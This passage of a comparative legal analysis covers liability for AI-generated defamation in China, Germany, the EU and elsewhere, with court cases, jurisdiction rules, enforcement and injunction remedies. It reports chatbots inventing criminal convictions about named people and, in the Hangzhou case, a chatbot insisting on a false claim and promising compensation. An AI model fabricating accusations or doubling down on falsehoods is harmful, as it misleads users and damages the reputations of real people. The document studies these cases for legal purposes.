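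The false answer cited a page whose title presented it as the criminal judgment in an explosion case against a Li Xiaoliang. Baidu told the appeal court that its model could not reliably distinguish people with the same name and had matched the lawyer's portrait to a source about another Li Xiaoliang. The judiciary's newspaper, in an account reproduced by Sina's *“AI幻觉”编造罪名，平台被判担责* (2026), describes the criminal sentence as invented, with no real judgment behind it. The two accounts are consistent if this means that no court had ever convicted the lawyer.

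He complained to Baidu's legal department, its hotline and email address, and the Beijing city hotline. Baidu replied more than once, but he found that the false associations kept coming back. NetEase reports that he sent his lawyer's letter on 27 September, three days before the disputed AI answer. On that account, Baidu knew that its search pages linked him with crime but could not have known about that answer. Sina reports that he complained after the answer appeared. The order would matter a great deal in a legal system that requires notice of a specific falsehood, but it evidently did not decide this case.

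Li asked the court to order deletion, an apology pinned to Baidu's home page for eight months, and more than 450,000 yuan. Baidu argued that the content came from third-party websites and that the answer depended on his prompt, in which "sentenced to how many years" weighed more than "lawyer". Baidu also argued that the technology was immature in 2024 and that it could not have foreseen the harm, and it invoked a principle of "technological neutrality". Li answered that he had not thought of searching for his own prison sentence but had clicked on a phrase that Baidu suggested.

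A district court in Nanjing found that Baidu had infringed Li Xiaoliang's right to reputation, and the Nanjing Intermediate People's Court upheld the decision. The judges reasoned that the AI feature had moved from "information integration" to "content output". Baidu had used AI to combine text with a photograph and had displayed the result publicly, so it owed a higher duty to check than a search engine that lists pages. The photograph made it easy to identify which Li Xiaoliang the text was about.

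This closely resembles the Munich reasoning, although the two courts applied different codes. The Nanjing courts also ruled that Baidu's search suggestions did not infringe Li's rights, but published accounts do not explain why. The result is worth comparing with the French ruling of 2013, because the judges treated automatic suggestions as harmless and an automatic answer on the same company's search page as unlawful. It is also hard on Li, since Baidu's suggestion had led him to the false answer.

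Baidu had already deleted the answer, so the district court ordered only a written apology, and it refused to award money because Li had not proved any loss. Legal Daily's *舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026) adds that the court took account of the early state of the technology and of Baidu's later corrections. Baidu did not apologise within the ten days allowed, so Li applied for compulsory enforcement. Baidu apologised in September 2026, nearly two years after the answer appeared, saying that it respected the judgment but that such errors were hard to avoid anywhere in the world at that stage of the technology. It has also asked for a retrial.

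By then, Li had found that Baidu's chatbot no longer answered questions about him. When a reporter asked it on 22 September who Li was, it replied that it had found no directly relevant content, though it answered questions about other lawyers. Li objects that this also blocks answers about other people who share his name, and he may sue again. This is a poor correction for a lawyer who needs clients to find him, but it does stop the false statement, and a doctor who mainly feared being taken for a criminal might accept it.

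### How much fault Chinese courts require

The doctor's position in China depends on how a court judges the company's care. The Hangzhou Internet Court gave the leading judgment on 29 December 2025, according to the Chambers guide *Product Liability and Safety* (2026). *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) describes the facts. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him false information about one of the campuses. When he objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it acknowledged the error in its reply and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

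The court held that an AI is not a legal person, so its promise bound neither itself nor the company. It classified the chatbot as a service, so the fault rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code applies rather than strict product liability. It reasoned that a chatbot has no single specified use and no workable quality standard, that the information it generates is not normally highly dangerous, and that its provider has limited power to foresee or control each answer. The court also reasoned that strict liability might hold the industry back.

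The court said that a provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and its system retrieved sources before answering, so it was not at fault. Liang also had no evidence of a loss, and the court found that the error had not influenced his decision about the application.

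The ruling is good for chatbot companies, but it does not settle the doctor's case. The judges stressed that Liang claimed purely economic harm, not injury to an absolute right such as a personality right. A claimant who suffers only economic harm must show that the defendant breached a duty of care for the conduct to count as unlawful. This implies that falsely reporting a conviction could be unlawful simply because it injures a protected right, though the doctor would still need to show fault to win compensation.

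The two courts also described AI companies' control differently. The Hangzhou court doubted that a provider can foresee and control what its system generates, while the Nanjing court based liability on the company's control. Xu Minchuan, a law professor quoted in Sina's account, reads the Nanjing ruling as requiring care in proportion to a company's technical control. He thinks a company offering AI answers to the public should foresee problems in subjects such as criminal records and have filters, fact checks and quick correction ready for them. The newspaper commentary reprinted in CFi.cn's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reconciles the cases similarly, arguing that courts ask whether a company met the duty that matches its control, whatever the AI wrote.

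That is plausible but leaves the key point open. A provider cannot check every campus address, but it can recognise that a sentence about a named person's prison term is risky and require a matching source. The difficulty is the first duty set by the Hangzhou court, to screen out prohibited content. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads it as a duty of result, meaning a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates such content. China's interim rules on generative AI forbid infringing other people's reputation. If that makes false accusations prohibited content, a provider would be at fault for every one of them, which is close to the strict liability that the court rejected. The Nanjing judgment does not seem to go that far, since the responsible judge said that providers should not bear absolute liability for every technical problem. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court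 holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) also presents it as stopping short of strict liability.

The doctor in the example has a stronger case on fault than Li had, because the company ignored a complaint about the sentence she objects to. She could still get little more than an apology. *China’s top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court, in its March 2026 report to parliament, claimed to have grasped the "margin for error" in technological innovation. Courts that follow this line are likely to keep awards low while the technology is new. That argument will weaken as the technology matures, and Baidu's lawyers were already relying on conditions in 2024.

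The Hangzhou and Nanjing rulings are compatible, although the Hangzhou court did not treat a chatbot's promise as the company's own and the Nanjing court held a company responsible for its AI's words. A promise requires an intention to be bound, whereas liability for harming somebody's reputation requires only conduct and fault. In a case like Starbuck's, where a claimant wants to use a chatbot's "confession" against its owner, the Hangzhou court's reasoning implies that the confession would not count as the company's own statement.

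### Companions, and users who publish

Chinese courts had already held a company responsible for AI content about a real person before the Nanjing case, though that earlier case involved no accusation. The Beijing Internet Court's *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of model cases, describes a bookkeeping app in which users could create an "AI companion" with a name, a portrait and a relationship such as boyfriend or mother. Many users based their companion on a celebrity surnamed He, without his consent. The company's algorithm sorted these companions by relationship and recommended them to other users. Users could also "train" a companion by uploading texts and pictures, which the app used to build a stock of flirtatious lines and picture messages to send in conversation.

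The court found that the company had violated He's rights to his name and image and his general personality right. The company argued in effect that its users had done this, but the court held that the company was no longer a neutral technical service. It had used its rules and algorithms to organise and encourage users to create the character, so it was liable as a content provider and had to apologise publicly and pay damages. The company appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

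The case shows that Chinese law, like German law, can protect someone whose reputation has not suffered. A chatbot that played the doctor in invented conversations could infringe her dignity even if it portrayed her as brilliant. The case also counters the defence that the user wrote the prompt, at least where the company's design invites the result. It would help less against a general chatbot that a user prompts to impersonate someone. National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that model cases of this kind do not bind other courts, but the Supreme People's Court has endorsed this one, which gives it more weight than most.

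Chinese courts are strict with users who publish AI text. The Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由* (2026) reports a case in which a man asked an AI for a short script on a live-streaming host's death that would encourage people to look after their health. He then asked it to add press reports, and read the result out in a video. According to the script, the host had streamed for 15 hours a day, and his or her team had pressed for more broadcasts after a doctor advised rest. The agency that managed the host sued for 30,000 yuan. The man filed a screen recording to show that the AI had drawn on several online articles, but the court held that he should have checked them himself. He had neither named his sources nor proved the claims. He had to apologise and pay part of the sum.

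A German court might have treated him more leniently under the lay privilege if he had relied on press reports that supported the script. The Chinese judges seem to have given him no credit for relying on press articles, though it is unclear from the published summary whether those articles contained the accusations.

The Guangzhou Internet Court looked more closely at how the user had steered the system. Yangcheng Evening News' *依法惩治“按键伤企”* (2026) describes a blogger who gave an AI a 1,700-character document with supposed details of an executive's crimes and asked for at least 10,000 characters. After seven rounds he had more than 15,000 characters, including claims that the executive's company had inflated its profits. The article drew 11,000 readers. The executive was under criminal investigation, but the court found no basis for the details and held the blogger liable to the company.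 He had fed the AI false material, prompted it towards the accusation, checked nothing and not labelled the text as AI-generated. This is a clear example of the provoked output that the GEMA judges in Munich mentioned but did not define. The AI's provider was not part of the published dispute, so the case does not show whether it would have been liable.

The doctor could get the fastest relief under Article 997 of the Civil Code, which lets a court order someone to stop a current or imminent violation of personality rights if waiting would cause damage that is hard to repair. Li does not seem to have used it. In another Guangzhou case, a games company applied for an interim order against a newspaper. The court quickly called a hearing, and the newspaper agreed to delete its articles the same day without admitting wrongdoing. That dispute was about human reporting, but the procedure does not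 depend on who wrote the text.

The table compares the doctor's position in the four countries.

| Country | Basis of the claim | Is fault necessary? | Defendant | Fastest remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | General personality right, with section 1004 of the Civil Code by analogy | Not for an order to stop | The company running the AI service, though no higher court has yet confirmed this for search answers | Preliminary injunction |
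| France | Press law of 1881; Article 9 of the Civil Code only for private life | Intention, which courts normally presume, but not for automated search suggestions | Publication director, then author, then producer; unsettled for AI answers | Accelerated order under the 2004 digital economy law |
| Switzerland | Article 28 of the Civil Code | Not for an order to stop | Anyone who takes part in the infringement | Interim order |
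| China | Article 1024 of the Civil Code | Yes for compensation; the Nanjing courts also found fault before ordering an apology | The company whose AI generates the answer, and any user who publishes it unchecked | Order under Article 997 |

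## Choosing the court and the governing law

The differences between these countries' laws help a claimant only if she can use the law that favours her. The falsehood may come from a service run by an Irish company on a model trained by a Californian laboratory. She first needs a court with jurisdiction, the power to hear the case. That court then applies its conflict rules, which determine whose law governs a dispute with links to several countries. If she wins and the company does not comply, she needs a country that will enforce the judgment.

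Any of these steps can decide the outcome. A claim that fails in Georgia, as Mark Walters's did, might lead to an order in Germany to stop the false statements. But a German judgment against a company with no money or business in Europe may have no practical effect.

### Suing a company in another EU country

The Brussels I Regulation (No 1215/2012) determines which member state's courts may hear a civil case against a defendant based in the EU. Under its basic rule, claimants sue in the defendant's home courts, which for many AI services are in Ireland. For wrongful acts, Article 7(2) also lets them sue in the place "where the harmful event occurred or may occur", which could be anywhere when the harm happens online.

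*Victims of infringements of personality rights by means of the internet* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2011) summarises the *eDate* judgment, which dealt with this problem. A German convicted of murdering an actor wanted an Austrian website to stop using his full name, and the French actor Olivier Martinez sued the publisher of Britain's Sunday Mirror over an article about his private life. The Court reasoned that online content reaches an indefinite number of people at once, which makes the damage hard to locate, and that the court at the victim's centre of interests, usually in the country where they habitually live, can best assess it. Victims can sue for all the damage there or where the publisher is established. They can also sue in any member state where the content is or was accessible, but only for the damage in that state.

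Companies have the same choice under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bolagsupplysningen and Ilsjan* (2017). A Swedish trade association had put an Estonian firm on an online blacklist for fraud and refused to remove the entry or the comments about it. The Court held that a company's centre of interests is where it carries out the main part of its business, because its reputation is strongest there. For the Estonian firm, this was Sweden. A company that cannot show where it mainly does business cannot sue for all its damage on this basis.

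In the publishers' case, LG München I simply treated their registered office as the centre of their interests. The result was very probably right for a publisher of German magazines. But the Court of Justice had held that a registered office is not decisive, so a company that trades mainly abroad cannot rely on the same argument.

The Estonian firm also wanted the association to correct and delete the content. The Court held that such a claim is indivisible, because online content is in principle available everywhere, so only a court with power to rule on the entire damage can grant it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dissemination of allegedly disparaging remarks on the internet* (2021) describes *Gtflix*, in which a Czech producer of adult films sued a Hungarian competitor in France over disparaging comments. The French courts could award compensation for damage in France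 merely because people there could read the comments, but they could not order the comments removed.

Partial claims are therefore of little use to most victims of AI falsehoods, who mainly want the system to stop producing the text. Partial claims may suit a company that has lost customers in several countries. A claimant could also argue that the Court's reason for treating removal as indivisible does not apply to AI answers. A web page is normally the same in every country, but an AI operator can block a statement for users in France alone, so a French court could confine its order to France. The Court has not recognised this exception, so the claimant's home court is the safer choice.

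The text must also identify the claimant. Lutzi (2021), in *Case C-800/19*, reports that a Polish Holocaust survivor could not sue a German publisher in Poland over the phrase "Polish extermination camp". The court at the claimant's centre of interests has jurisdiction on that basis only if the content contains objective elements that identify the claimant, directly or indirectly, as an individual. An AI answer that gives a doctor's town and post but not her name should meet this condition. One that accuses all the surgeons at a large hospital of fraud probably would not.

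The rule is simpler for claims under the GDPR. Article 79(2) allows people to sue where they habitually live or where the controller has an establishment, as the BGH (2020) confirmed for a claim to remove a search result.

### Suing an American company in Germany

If the defendant is based outside the EU, Brussels I generally leaves jurisdiction to national law. Section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure gives jurisdiction to the court where a wrongful act took place, including the place where it harmed a protected right. The BGH's *Internationale Zuständigkeit deutscher Gerichte* (2010) adapted this rule to the internet. In 2001 the New York Times had published an article on its website describing a businessman living in Germany as a gold smuggler with links to Russian organised crime. Two lower courts refused to hear his claim. The appeal court pointed out that only 14,484 registered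 readers, about half a percent of the total, had given Germany as their home.

The BGH reversed. It agreed that mere accessibility was not enough, because publishers would then face lawsuits in every country. The content must have an objectively clear connection with Germany, which exists if people there are considerably more likely to read it than its mere accessibility would suggest, and if their reading it would harm the claimant's personality right there. The publisher does not have to aim at German readers. The number of readers is only an indication, because a single reader from the claimant's own circle can be enough to damage his standing, and because an injunction concerns future conduct.

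This reasoning suits AI answers, because victims can rarely find out how many people have seen one. The BGH (2018) also applied the test to Google's American company, after a lawyer objected to a search result for his surname. The result appeared in German on google.de and linked to a German report about his work in Germany. He lost the case, but the German courts had jurisdiction.

When Campact sued xAI, LG Hamburg followed a BGH decision, evidently the New York Times ruling, though the published order redacts its name. Grok had replied in German beneath a German post, and its reply concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' English summary, *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, notes that the court relied on this particular post, not on Grok's general availability in Germany. The judges also found that the post was intended for German readers, which is more than the BGH requires.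 An English answer that calls a Hamburg surgeon a convicted criminal could therefore also meet the test, since the people most likely to look her up are her patients and colleagues.

### Why the Munich court applied German law

A court with jurisdiction does not necessarily apply its own law. For most wrongful acts, the EU's Rome II Regulation applies the law of the country where the damage occurs. But Article 1(2)(g) excludes violations of privacy and personality rights, including defamation. The EU's legislators could not agree on a rule for them, partly because publishers feared having to obey the law of every country where people read their work. Each member state therefore uses its own rules to decide which law applies.

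Under Article 40 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code, German courts start from the law of the country where the defendant acted, which for an AI answer could be Ireland or California. However, the injured person can demand the law of the country where the harm occurred if they do so early in the first-instance proceedings. The two publishers did this in their application, and LG München I applied German law because the texts were mainly addressed to German-speaking users. In the 2018 case, the BGH located the harm where the lawyer lived and worked. That is a better test for AI systems because they answer in whatever language the user chooses.

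The Munich judges also found that EU law did not displace the German rules. The GDPR in principle takes precedence over national law, but it did not apply because the claimants were companies. The parts of the AI Act already in force gave affected people only the right to complain to a market surveillance authority, in addition to their existing remedies. The Digital Services Act leaves orders to stop an infringement to national courts.

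The GDPR is a harder problem for individuals. In 2020, the BGH treated the regulation as exhaustive for the removal of search results, so the claimant could not rely on German personality law. An AI company could use the same argument against someone like the doctor in Aachen. That argument has been weaker since the Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling on preventive orders, and it applies poorly if an AI answer is the company's own statement rather than a search result. Until the BGH rules on the question, an individual is safest relying on both the GDPR and German personality law.

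The *eDate* judgment adds a limit that helps companies based in the EU. Under the E-Commerce Directive, a country may not in principle subject an online service to stricter requirements than those of the member state where the service is established. Iacino (2012), in *Jurisdiction in cases involving breaches of personality rights*, explains that member states do not have to turn this limit into a conflict-of-laws rule. A German court still applies German law, but it may have to check whether the result is stricter than under the law of the service's home state, such as Ireland. The directive allows exceptions in individual cases, for instance to protect human dignity.

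The Munich judgment does not discuss this limit, although its use of Article 7(2) implies that the defendant was based in the EU. Comparing German with Irish law would probably not have changed the outcome for Google, because an accusation of fraud is also defamatory in Ireland, where the defendant normally has to prove that it is true. The comparison could matter for an invented quotation that does not harm the person's reputation, which is all that Irish defamation law protects. An American company sued directly cannot invoke the limit, so in this respect a European subsidiary is better protected than its parent.

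Even a claimant who meets all these requirements can lose on the merits. After *eDate*, the BGH confirmed that the German courts had jurisdiction over the convicted murderer's claim but rejected the claim itself.

### Enforcing the order abroad

Google asked the Munich court to confine its order to Germany. The judges refused because Article 7 of Brussels I gave them jurisdiction over a cross-border dispute and Article 36 requires other member states to recognise their decision. A claimant can enforce a judgment in another member state without first getting a separate court declaration. This also applies to judgments against companies from outside the EU, so a German judgment against xAI could be enforced against its assets in Ireland.

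If a court issued an urgent order without summoning the defendant, as apparently happened in Aachen, the claimant must serve it on the company before enforcing it in another member state. Courts can also refuse enforcement on a few grounds, including public policy. In October 2024, in a dispute between Real Madrid and Le Monde, the Court of Justice held that a court must refuse to enforce a defamation award to the extent that enforcing it would manifestly breach press freedom. An AI company could try this argument, but it is much weaker against an order to stop displaying one false sentence that no journalist wrote.

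The SPEECH Act of 2010 makes foreign defamation judgments hard to enforce in the United States. Congress passed it after wealthy claimants had used English courts to sue American authors whose books had hardly any readers in England. American courts can recognise a foreign defamation judgment only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if an American court would also have found the defendant liable. The foreign court must also have met American standards of due process when it took jurisdiction. The claimant must prove that these conditions are met, and a company that successfully resists enforcement can normally recover its legal fees.

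A claimant cannot avoid the Act by calling the claim a personality right, because the Act's definition of defamation includes similar claims that speech is false, has damaged someone's reputation or has put them in a false light. A German order based on section 186 of the Criminal Code, which requires the speaker to prove the truth, would fail the first test. The claimant would then have to convince an American court that the company was at least negligent, which Walters could not do. Preliminary injunctions fall outside the Act, which applies only to final judgments, but American courts rarely enforce foreign orders other than those to pay money.

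For this reason, a European subsidiary often helps a claimant more than a good argument about attribution. If it runs the service for European users, the claimant can sue it as the deployer, serve it within the EU and enforce against its bank accounts. A company that depends on European customers also has a commercial reason to obey the court. But a subsidiary that only sells advertising or advises customers may have no control over the answers and does not owe its parent's debts. Claimants can check the terms of use and the legal notice to see which company offers the service. The Amsterdam court's order on Grok avoided much of this difficulty by binding both American and Irish companies.

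### A claimant in Austria

Suppose a chatbot tells users that a nurse in Graz was convicted of stealing medicines. An Irish company runs the service in Europe, and its Californian parent trained the model.

The nurse can sue the Irish company in Austria, where she habitually lives, for all her damage and for an order to stop. She could also sue in Ireland, where the company is based. If a hospital in Munich withdrew a job offer because of the answer, a German court could award her damages for that loss, but on this basis it could not order the company to stop.

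The Austrian court would apply section 48 of Austria's Private International Law Act, not the German conflict rule. For personality claims, section 48 starts from the law of the country where the defendant acted, unless both sides have a stronger connection with another country. The company would argue that it acted in Ireland. The nurse would answer that it offered its service to people in Austria and displayed the accusation there. Hers is the better view, since that is how the answer reached the people who know her. An invented conviction would be defamatory under either law. She would gain more from Austrian law if the chatbot had invented something harmless about her, though the company could still object that Irish law was less strict.

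She can also base her claim on the GDPR, which applies regardless of which country's law the conflict rule selects and gives her the right to sue in Austria. If the company does not comply with a court order to stop, she can enforce the order in Ireland without starting a new case there.

The Californian parent is harder to sue. Austria's own procedural law decides whether an Austrian court may hear a personality claim against it, and the German test is not binding there. She cannot use the Brussels rule on joint defendants to add the parent to the Irish case, because that rule covers only defendants based in the EU. An Austrian judgment would be enforceable against the parent's European assets, including its shares in the Irish company, but hardly against its assets in California. If she sued in California instead, she would have to prove fault, as Walters and Robby Starbuck had to. Suing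 the parent may still be worth the effort if other companies' services run on the same model and repeat the accusation.

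## Getting the falsehood stopped, removed or corrected

In Germany, a claimant usually complains to the company first, then sends a formal warning letter, seeks a preliminary injunction and, if necessary, files a full lawsuit. Some claimants also want a retraction or a published reply. German courts developed these remedies mainly for newspapers, whose articles stay the same each time someone reads them. An AI answer may be different an hour later, so some of the remedies work much better than others.

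### The complaint and the warning letter

A good complaint quotes the false text, gives the search terms and the date, and explains in a sentence why each accusation is wrong. In Munich, Google objected that most of these explanations were missing.

The complaint does not have to anticipate every defence. OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026) concerned fake profiles on Meta's services that used the claimants' names and photographs. Meta wanted a fuller explanation of why the profiles were unlawful. The judges held that identifying the profiles and pointing out the impersonation was enough. The claimants could not know whether a namesake was running one of the accounts, but Meta could find out. The same reasoning helps the victim of an AI answer, who cannot see how the system produced the text.

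The judges did not decide whether a lawyer's letter is enough if the service has its own complaint form. Claimants can avoid the question by using both, as the publishers did.

The warning letter (*Abmahnung*) demands that the company stop and sign an undertaking not to repeat the statement and to pay the claimant a penalty for each breach. German law does not require this letter, but a claimant who skips it may have to bear the costs if the company gives in as soon as the lawsuit arrives. The letter can also save time in court. The Federal Constitutional Court normally requires judges to hear both sides even in urgent cases, but they can count the company's chance to answer the letter as that hearing if the claimant asks the court for the same thing as in the letter.

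Companies that run AI systems have reason to refuse to sign such a promise, because it normally has no end date, covers reworded versions of the statement, and makes the company pay even when a contractor is at fault. A newspaper can keep the promise by instructing its editors, but the operator of a language model has to rely on filters. Neither Google in the Munich case nor the clinic in the Hamm case signed one.

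### Why a changed answer does not end the dispute

By the time the Munich court heard the case in April 2026, the two overviews had disappeared. Google said machine learning had revised the text and users could no longer call it up. It argued that there was therefore no risk of repetition and no urgency.

LG München I accepted that the overviews varied and that Google was not displaying the disputed versions, "at least currently". It still found a risk of repetition because Google had not signed an undertaking and because, even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure that its algorithms would not produce the statements again.

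The first reason is that, under ordinary German law, one infringement creates a presumption that another will follow, and as a rule only a signed undertaking backed by a penalty removes that presumption. The same applies to a newspaper that deletes an article without signing one. The second reason is specific to AI. Randomness in the system's answers makes a false answer harder to record, but it also makes the operator's promise that the answer has gone for good much less believable.

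Claimants will nearly always win on the risk of recurrence, because no operator of a language model can rule it out. A company could object to this, but the consequence is modest because it can still sign an undertaking not to repeat the falsehood. The objection is stronger when the company has retired the model that made the mistake, as OpenAI said it had done with the version of ChatGPT that accused Arve Hjalmar Holmen of murder. A German court would probably still want an undertaking, since the new model may have learned from similar data and the company could easily promise what it says is already true.

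### The injunction and its deadlines

To get a preliminary injunction, the claimant must make both the claim and its urgency credible. The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH, 2025) held on 29 July 2025 that a court must in principle prohibit an ambiguous statement if one plausible reading of it infringes the personality right. A different test applies to claims for money.

Urgency depends largely on the claimant's behaviour, because waiting shows that the matter is not urgent. The time limits come from regional practice, not statute. Munich's courts traditionally allow about a month from the day the claimant learns of the infringement and who is responsible for it, while some other courts allow up to about two months. A claimant who waits for the company to finish its correspondence therefore risks missing the limit. In Munich, Google was still asking for more information three weeks after the publishers'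 first letter.

If a chatbot rewords a falsehood, the time for seeking an injunction probably does not start again. If a surgeon discovers in January that a chatbot describes him as a convicted fraudster, and applies for an injunction in June because it now calls him a convicted swindler, the court is likely to find that he has known of the accusation for five months. He can still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

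A company's conduct can also remove the urgency. OLG München treats urgency as separate from the risk of repetition and dependent on all the circumstances. A newspaper that deletes an article at once and promises not to restore it may avoid an injunction. Meta could not avoid one by deactivating the fake profiles, because its users could create new ones at any time and had already done so repeatedly. Meta also denied that it had to remove even identical profiles at other addresses.

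An AI company falls between the two. It controls its system, as a newspaper controls its pages, but it cannot predict what the system will write next. A company that blocks the accusation within hours, tests the block and commits in writing to maintain it would have a reasonable argument that the matter is not urgent. Google had done much less, and the Munich judges ordered it to stop without giving separate reasons on urgency.

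A claimant who obtains an injunction must have it served within a month or can no longer enforce it. If a higher court decides that the order was unjustified from the start, the claimant owes compensation for the damage it caused, even if the claimant was not careless. That damage should be small if the order covers only a few sentences about a bookshop, but it could be considerable if the order made a company switch off a whole feature.

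The company can accept the injunction as final, and most disputes end there. Otherwise it can make the claimant file an ordinary lawsuit, in which sworn statements are no longer enough and the court hears full evidence. An ordinary lawsuit takes far longer, but a claimant who has missed the deadline for an injunction normally has three years to file one, counted from the end of the year in which they learned of the falsehood.

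### Retraction and reply

An injunction does not correct what people have already read. German courts can also order a retraction, as the BGH did in the reader's letter case of 1954, but the requirements are stricter than for an injunction. The statement must be a factual assertion that is still harming the claimant, and the retraction must be a suitable and proportionate way to end that harm. The claimant must also prove that the statement is false. The rule that an accuser must prove a damaging claim does not apply here, because courts will not force anyone to declare untrue what may be true. Courts hardly ever order a retraction in urgent proceedings because it cannot be undone.

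Under these conditions, the publishers could have had few of the Munich accusations retracted. Some were opinions, which nobody has to retract. Google lost on most of the factual ones only because it could not prove them true, whereas a retraction would have required the publishers to prove them false. They could have done so mainly for the invented connection with two other businesses. Google's later overviews already warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious business, which is roughly what a court would have ordered.

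That warning reached the right audience, people who were searching for the shop and the word "scam". But the system that had made the accusation also wrote the warning, and its wording was not fixed, so it could disappear as easily as the accusation had. A fixed notice above the answer would be more reliable, though it would reach only future searchers and would remind each of them of the accusation. If a chatbot has user accounts, the company might be able to identify the people who received the false answer and write to them. A court could find that proportionate if three people had received an accusation of murder. No German court appears to have ordered this in a published decision.

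The right of reply is the least useful remedy. It lets a person publish their own version of the facts without proving that the original was false. Under section 20 of Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, it applies to online services with journalistic and editorial content. The person must send a signed text promptly, within six weeks of when the disputed text was last available and within three months of its first appearance. An AI answer has no editor, and nobody may know when it first appeared. Even if a court treated an AI news digest as editorial, the reply would have to accompany a text that the next reader will not see. The right still works against a newspaper that has reprinted the AI's falsehood.

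### How far a ban reaches when the words change

A ban on one exact sentence would be almost useless against a system that rarely writes the same sentence twice. German courts solved this problem long ago for human speakers by extending bans to statements that are essentially identical (*kerngleich*), meaning that they differ in form but keep the core of what the court prohibited. Otherwise a newspaper could evade an order by replacing an adjective. The core must be something the judges examined in the original case. The company must be able to tell from the order what it may not do, especially as a breach can lead to a fine.

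The following invented examples apply this rule to the Munich order in favour of the publishing house.

| Later AI answer about the shop | Covered by the ban? |
|---|---|
| It trades under changing names so that customers lose track of it | Yes, the same accusation in other words |
| It belongs to the same group as one of the two businesses named in the order | Yes, since the order prohibits claiming a connection |
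| It belongs to the same group as a third dubious company | No, since the court never examined that claim |
| Customers on a review portal complain that nobody answers the telephone | Probably not, since it reports complaints instead of asserting a fact |
| Any of the prohibited accusations, but in Google's AI Mode | Uncertain |

The last example is uncertain because the order prohibits the statements as shown "in so-called AI overviews" during a Google search. There is a good argument for treating AI Mode as essentially identical, since a reader gets the same accusation from the same company. Google could answer that the judges looked only at the design and function of the overviews. Claimants can avoid this dispute by asking for a ban on the statement in any AI-generated answer the company offers, although they may have to show that the accusation is likely to appear elsewhere.

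The rule works best for factual claims. A ban on calling a man a convicted fraudster remains right unless he is later convicted of fraud. By contrast, whether a company may call a shop "dubious" depends on the supporting facts, which may change with every answer. If a new overview used the same word and supported it with accurate reports, a court would have to weigh the interests again, and the old ban should not decide the matter.

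### Copies on social networks

Screenshots of an AI's false statement can stay online after the AI stops making it. A social network that stores them is only an indirect infringer, and EU law forbids member states to impose a general duty on such services to monitor what users post. A victim therefore needs to know whether one complaint obliges the network to find the other copies.

The EU Court of Justice's main ruling on removal orders is *Glawischnig-Piesczek* (C-18/18), of 3 October 2019. According to Austria's Supreme Court, the OGH, a Facebook user shared a newspaper article about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then chair of the Austrian Greens, and called her a "corrupt oaf" in the accompanying comment. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove posts worded identically to one already found unlawful, whoever uploaded them. The order may also cover posts with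 an equivalent meaning, but only if the differences in wording do not require the host to assess the content itself. The order must therefore specify what to look for, such as the person's name and the accusation, so that the host can rely on automated searches.

The judgment fits screenshots of an AI answer well, since the picture is the same in every post, but it fits users' paraphrases less well. A post that reads "ChatGPT invented a conviction for this doctor" uses almost the same words as the falsehood but means the opposite, so a host that filtered by keywords would delete it too.

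This limit protects hosts and should not help a company whose own system writes the text. An order to keep one accusation out of Google's own answers does not require Google to monitor what other people publish, so the German rule on essentially identical statements can apply in full. Google would have a better argument for the narrower European standard if a higher court decided, as the Berlin judges did in the perfume case, that overviews merely display other people's content.

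On 20 January 2026, OLG München applied these principles to the fake profiles and held that Meta had to act against identical and essentially identical profiles under other web addresses, including future ones, without a new complaint. Drawing on a Frankfurt decision, the court reasoned that only the platform can find all the copies, because victims cannot see posts in closed or private groups. It did not have to decide whether the claimants could ban every future fake profile in their names, but doubted it, because someone might share the name or run a plainly satirical or critical page.

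In a 2010 television discussion, the Green politician Renate Künast told the author Thilo Sarrazin, who had got another guest's surname wrong, that integration starts with a German like him remembering her name. A false version, in which integration starts with Germans learning Turkish, circulated on Facebook for years. Künast corrected it publicly in 2015 and sued in April 2021. In 2022 the regional court in Frankfurt required Meta itself to search for posts with the same core content, according to HateAid (2025), which is supporting the lawsuit. Meta had argued that it lacked the technical means and that victims should find and report the posts. The Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt upheld the ban in January 2024 for identical and essentially identical memes, but only those already on the platform when the judgment became final. A higher ruling on the subject is still some way off.

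The BGH suspended the case (VI ZR 64/24) in February 2025 to wait for the *Russmedia* judgment (Etteldorf, 2025, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks' liability for memes*). That judgment evidently left some questions open, because the BGH referred several to the Court of Justice after a hearing on 27 October 2026. The case therefore still has no final judgment after more than five years. Künast said at the hearing that a private person cannot hire 30 people to search the world for similar posts (Nicolaus). Her lawyer, Chan-jo Jun, welcomes the referral because courts in other countries would follow the answer too.

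Künast's argument is persuasive for a fixed quotation, which software can recognise in any layout, but it would be harder to apply to an invented criminal conviction that thousands of users retell in their own words. For now, victims in Germany can rely on rulings like the one from Munich, though the Court of Justice could still narrow them.

Under German law, victims can sometimes also require whoever started a falsehood to try to get it deleted from other websites that have repeated it. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Grenzen der Haftung für Drittveröffentlichungen und Anforderungen an die Bestimmtheit bei Hinwirkungsansprüchen* (2026) concerns how specific such a demand must be. Listing the individual web addresses is safest. An AI company might then have to write to websites that copied its answer and ask them to delete it, but it could not force them to.

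### Court fines and random output

If the company breaks the order, the claimant can apply for a fine under section 890 of the Code of Civil Procedure. Under the Munich order, Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, or detention of its managers for up to six months per breach and two years in total. The fine goes to the state, whereas a penalty for breaking an undertaking goes to the claimant.

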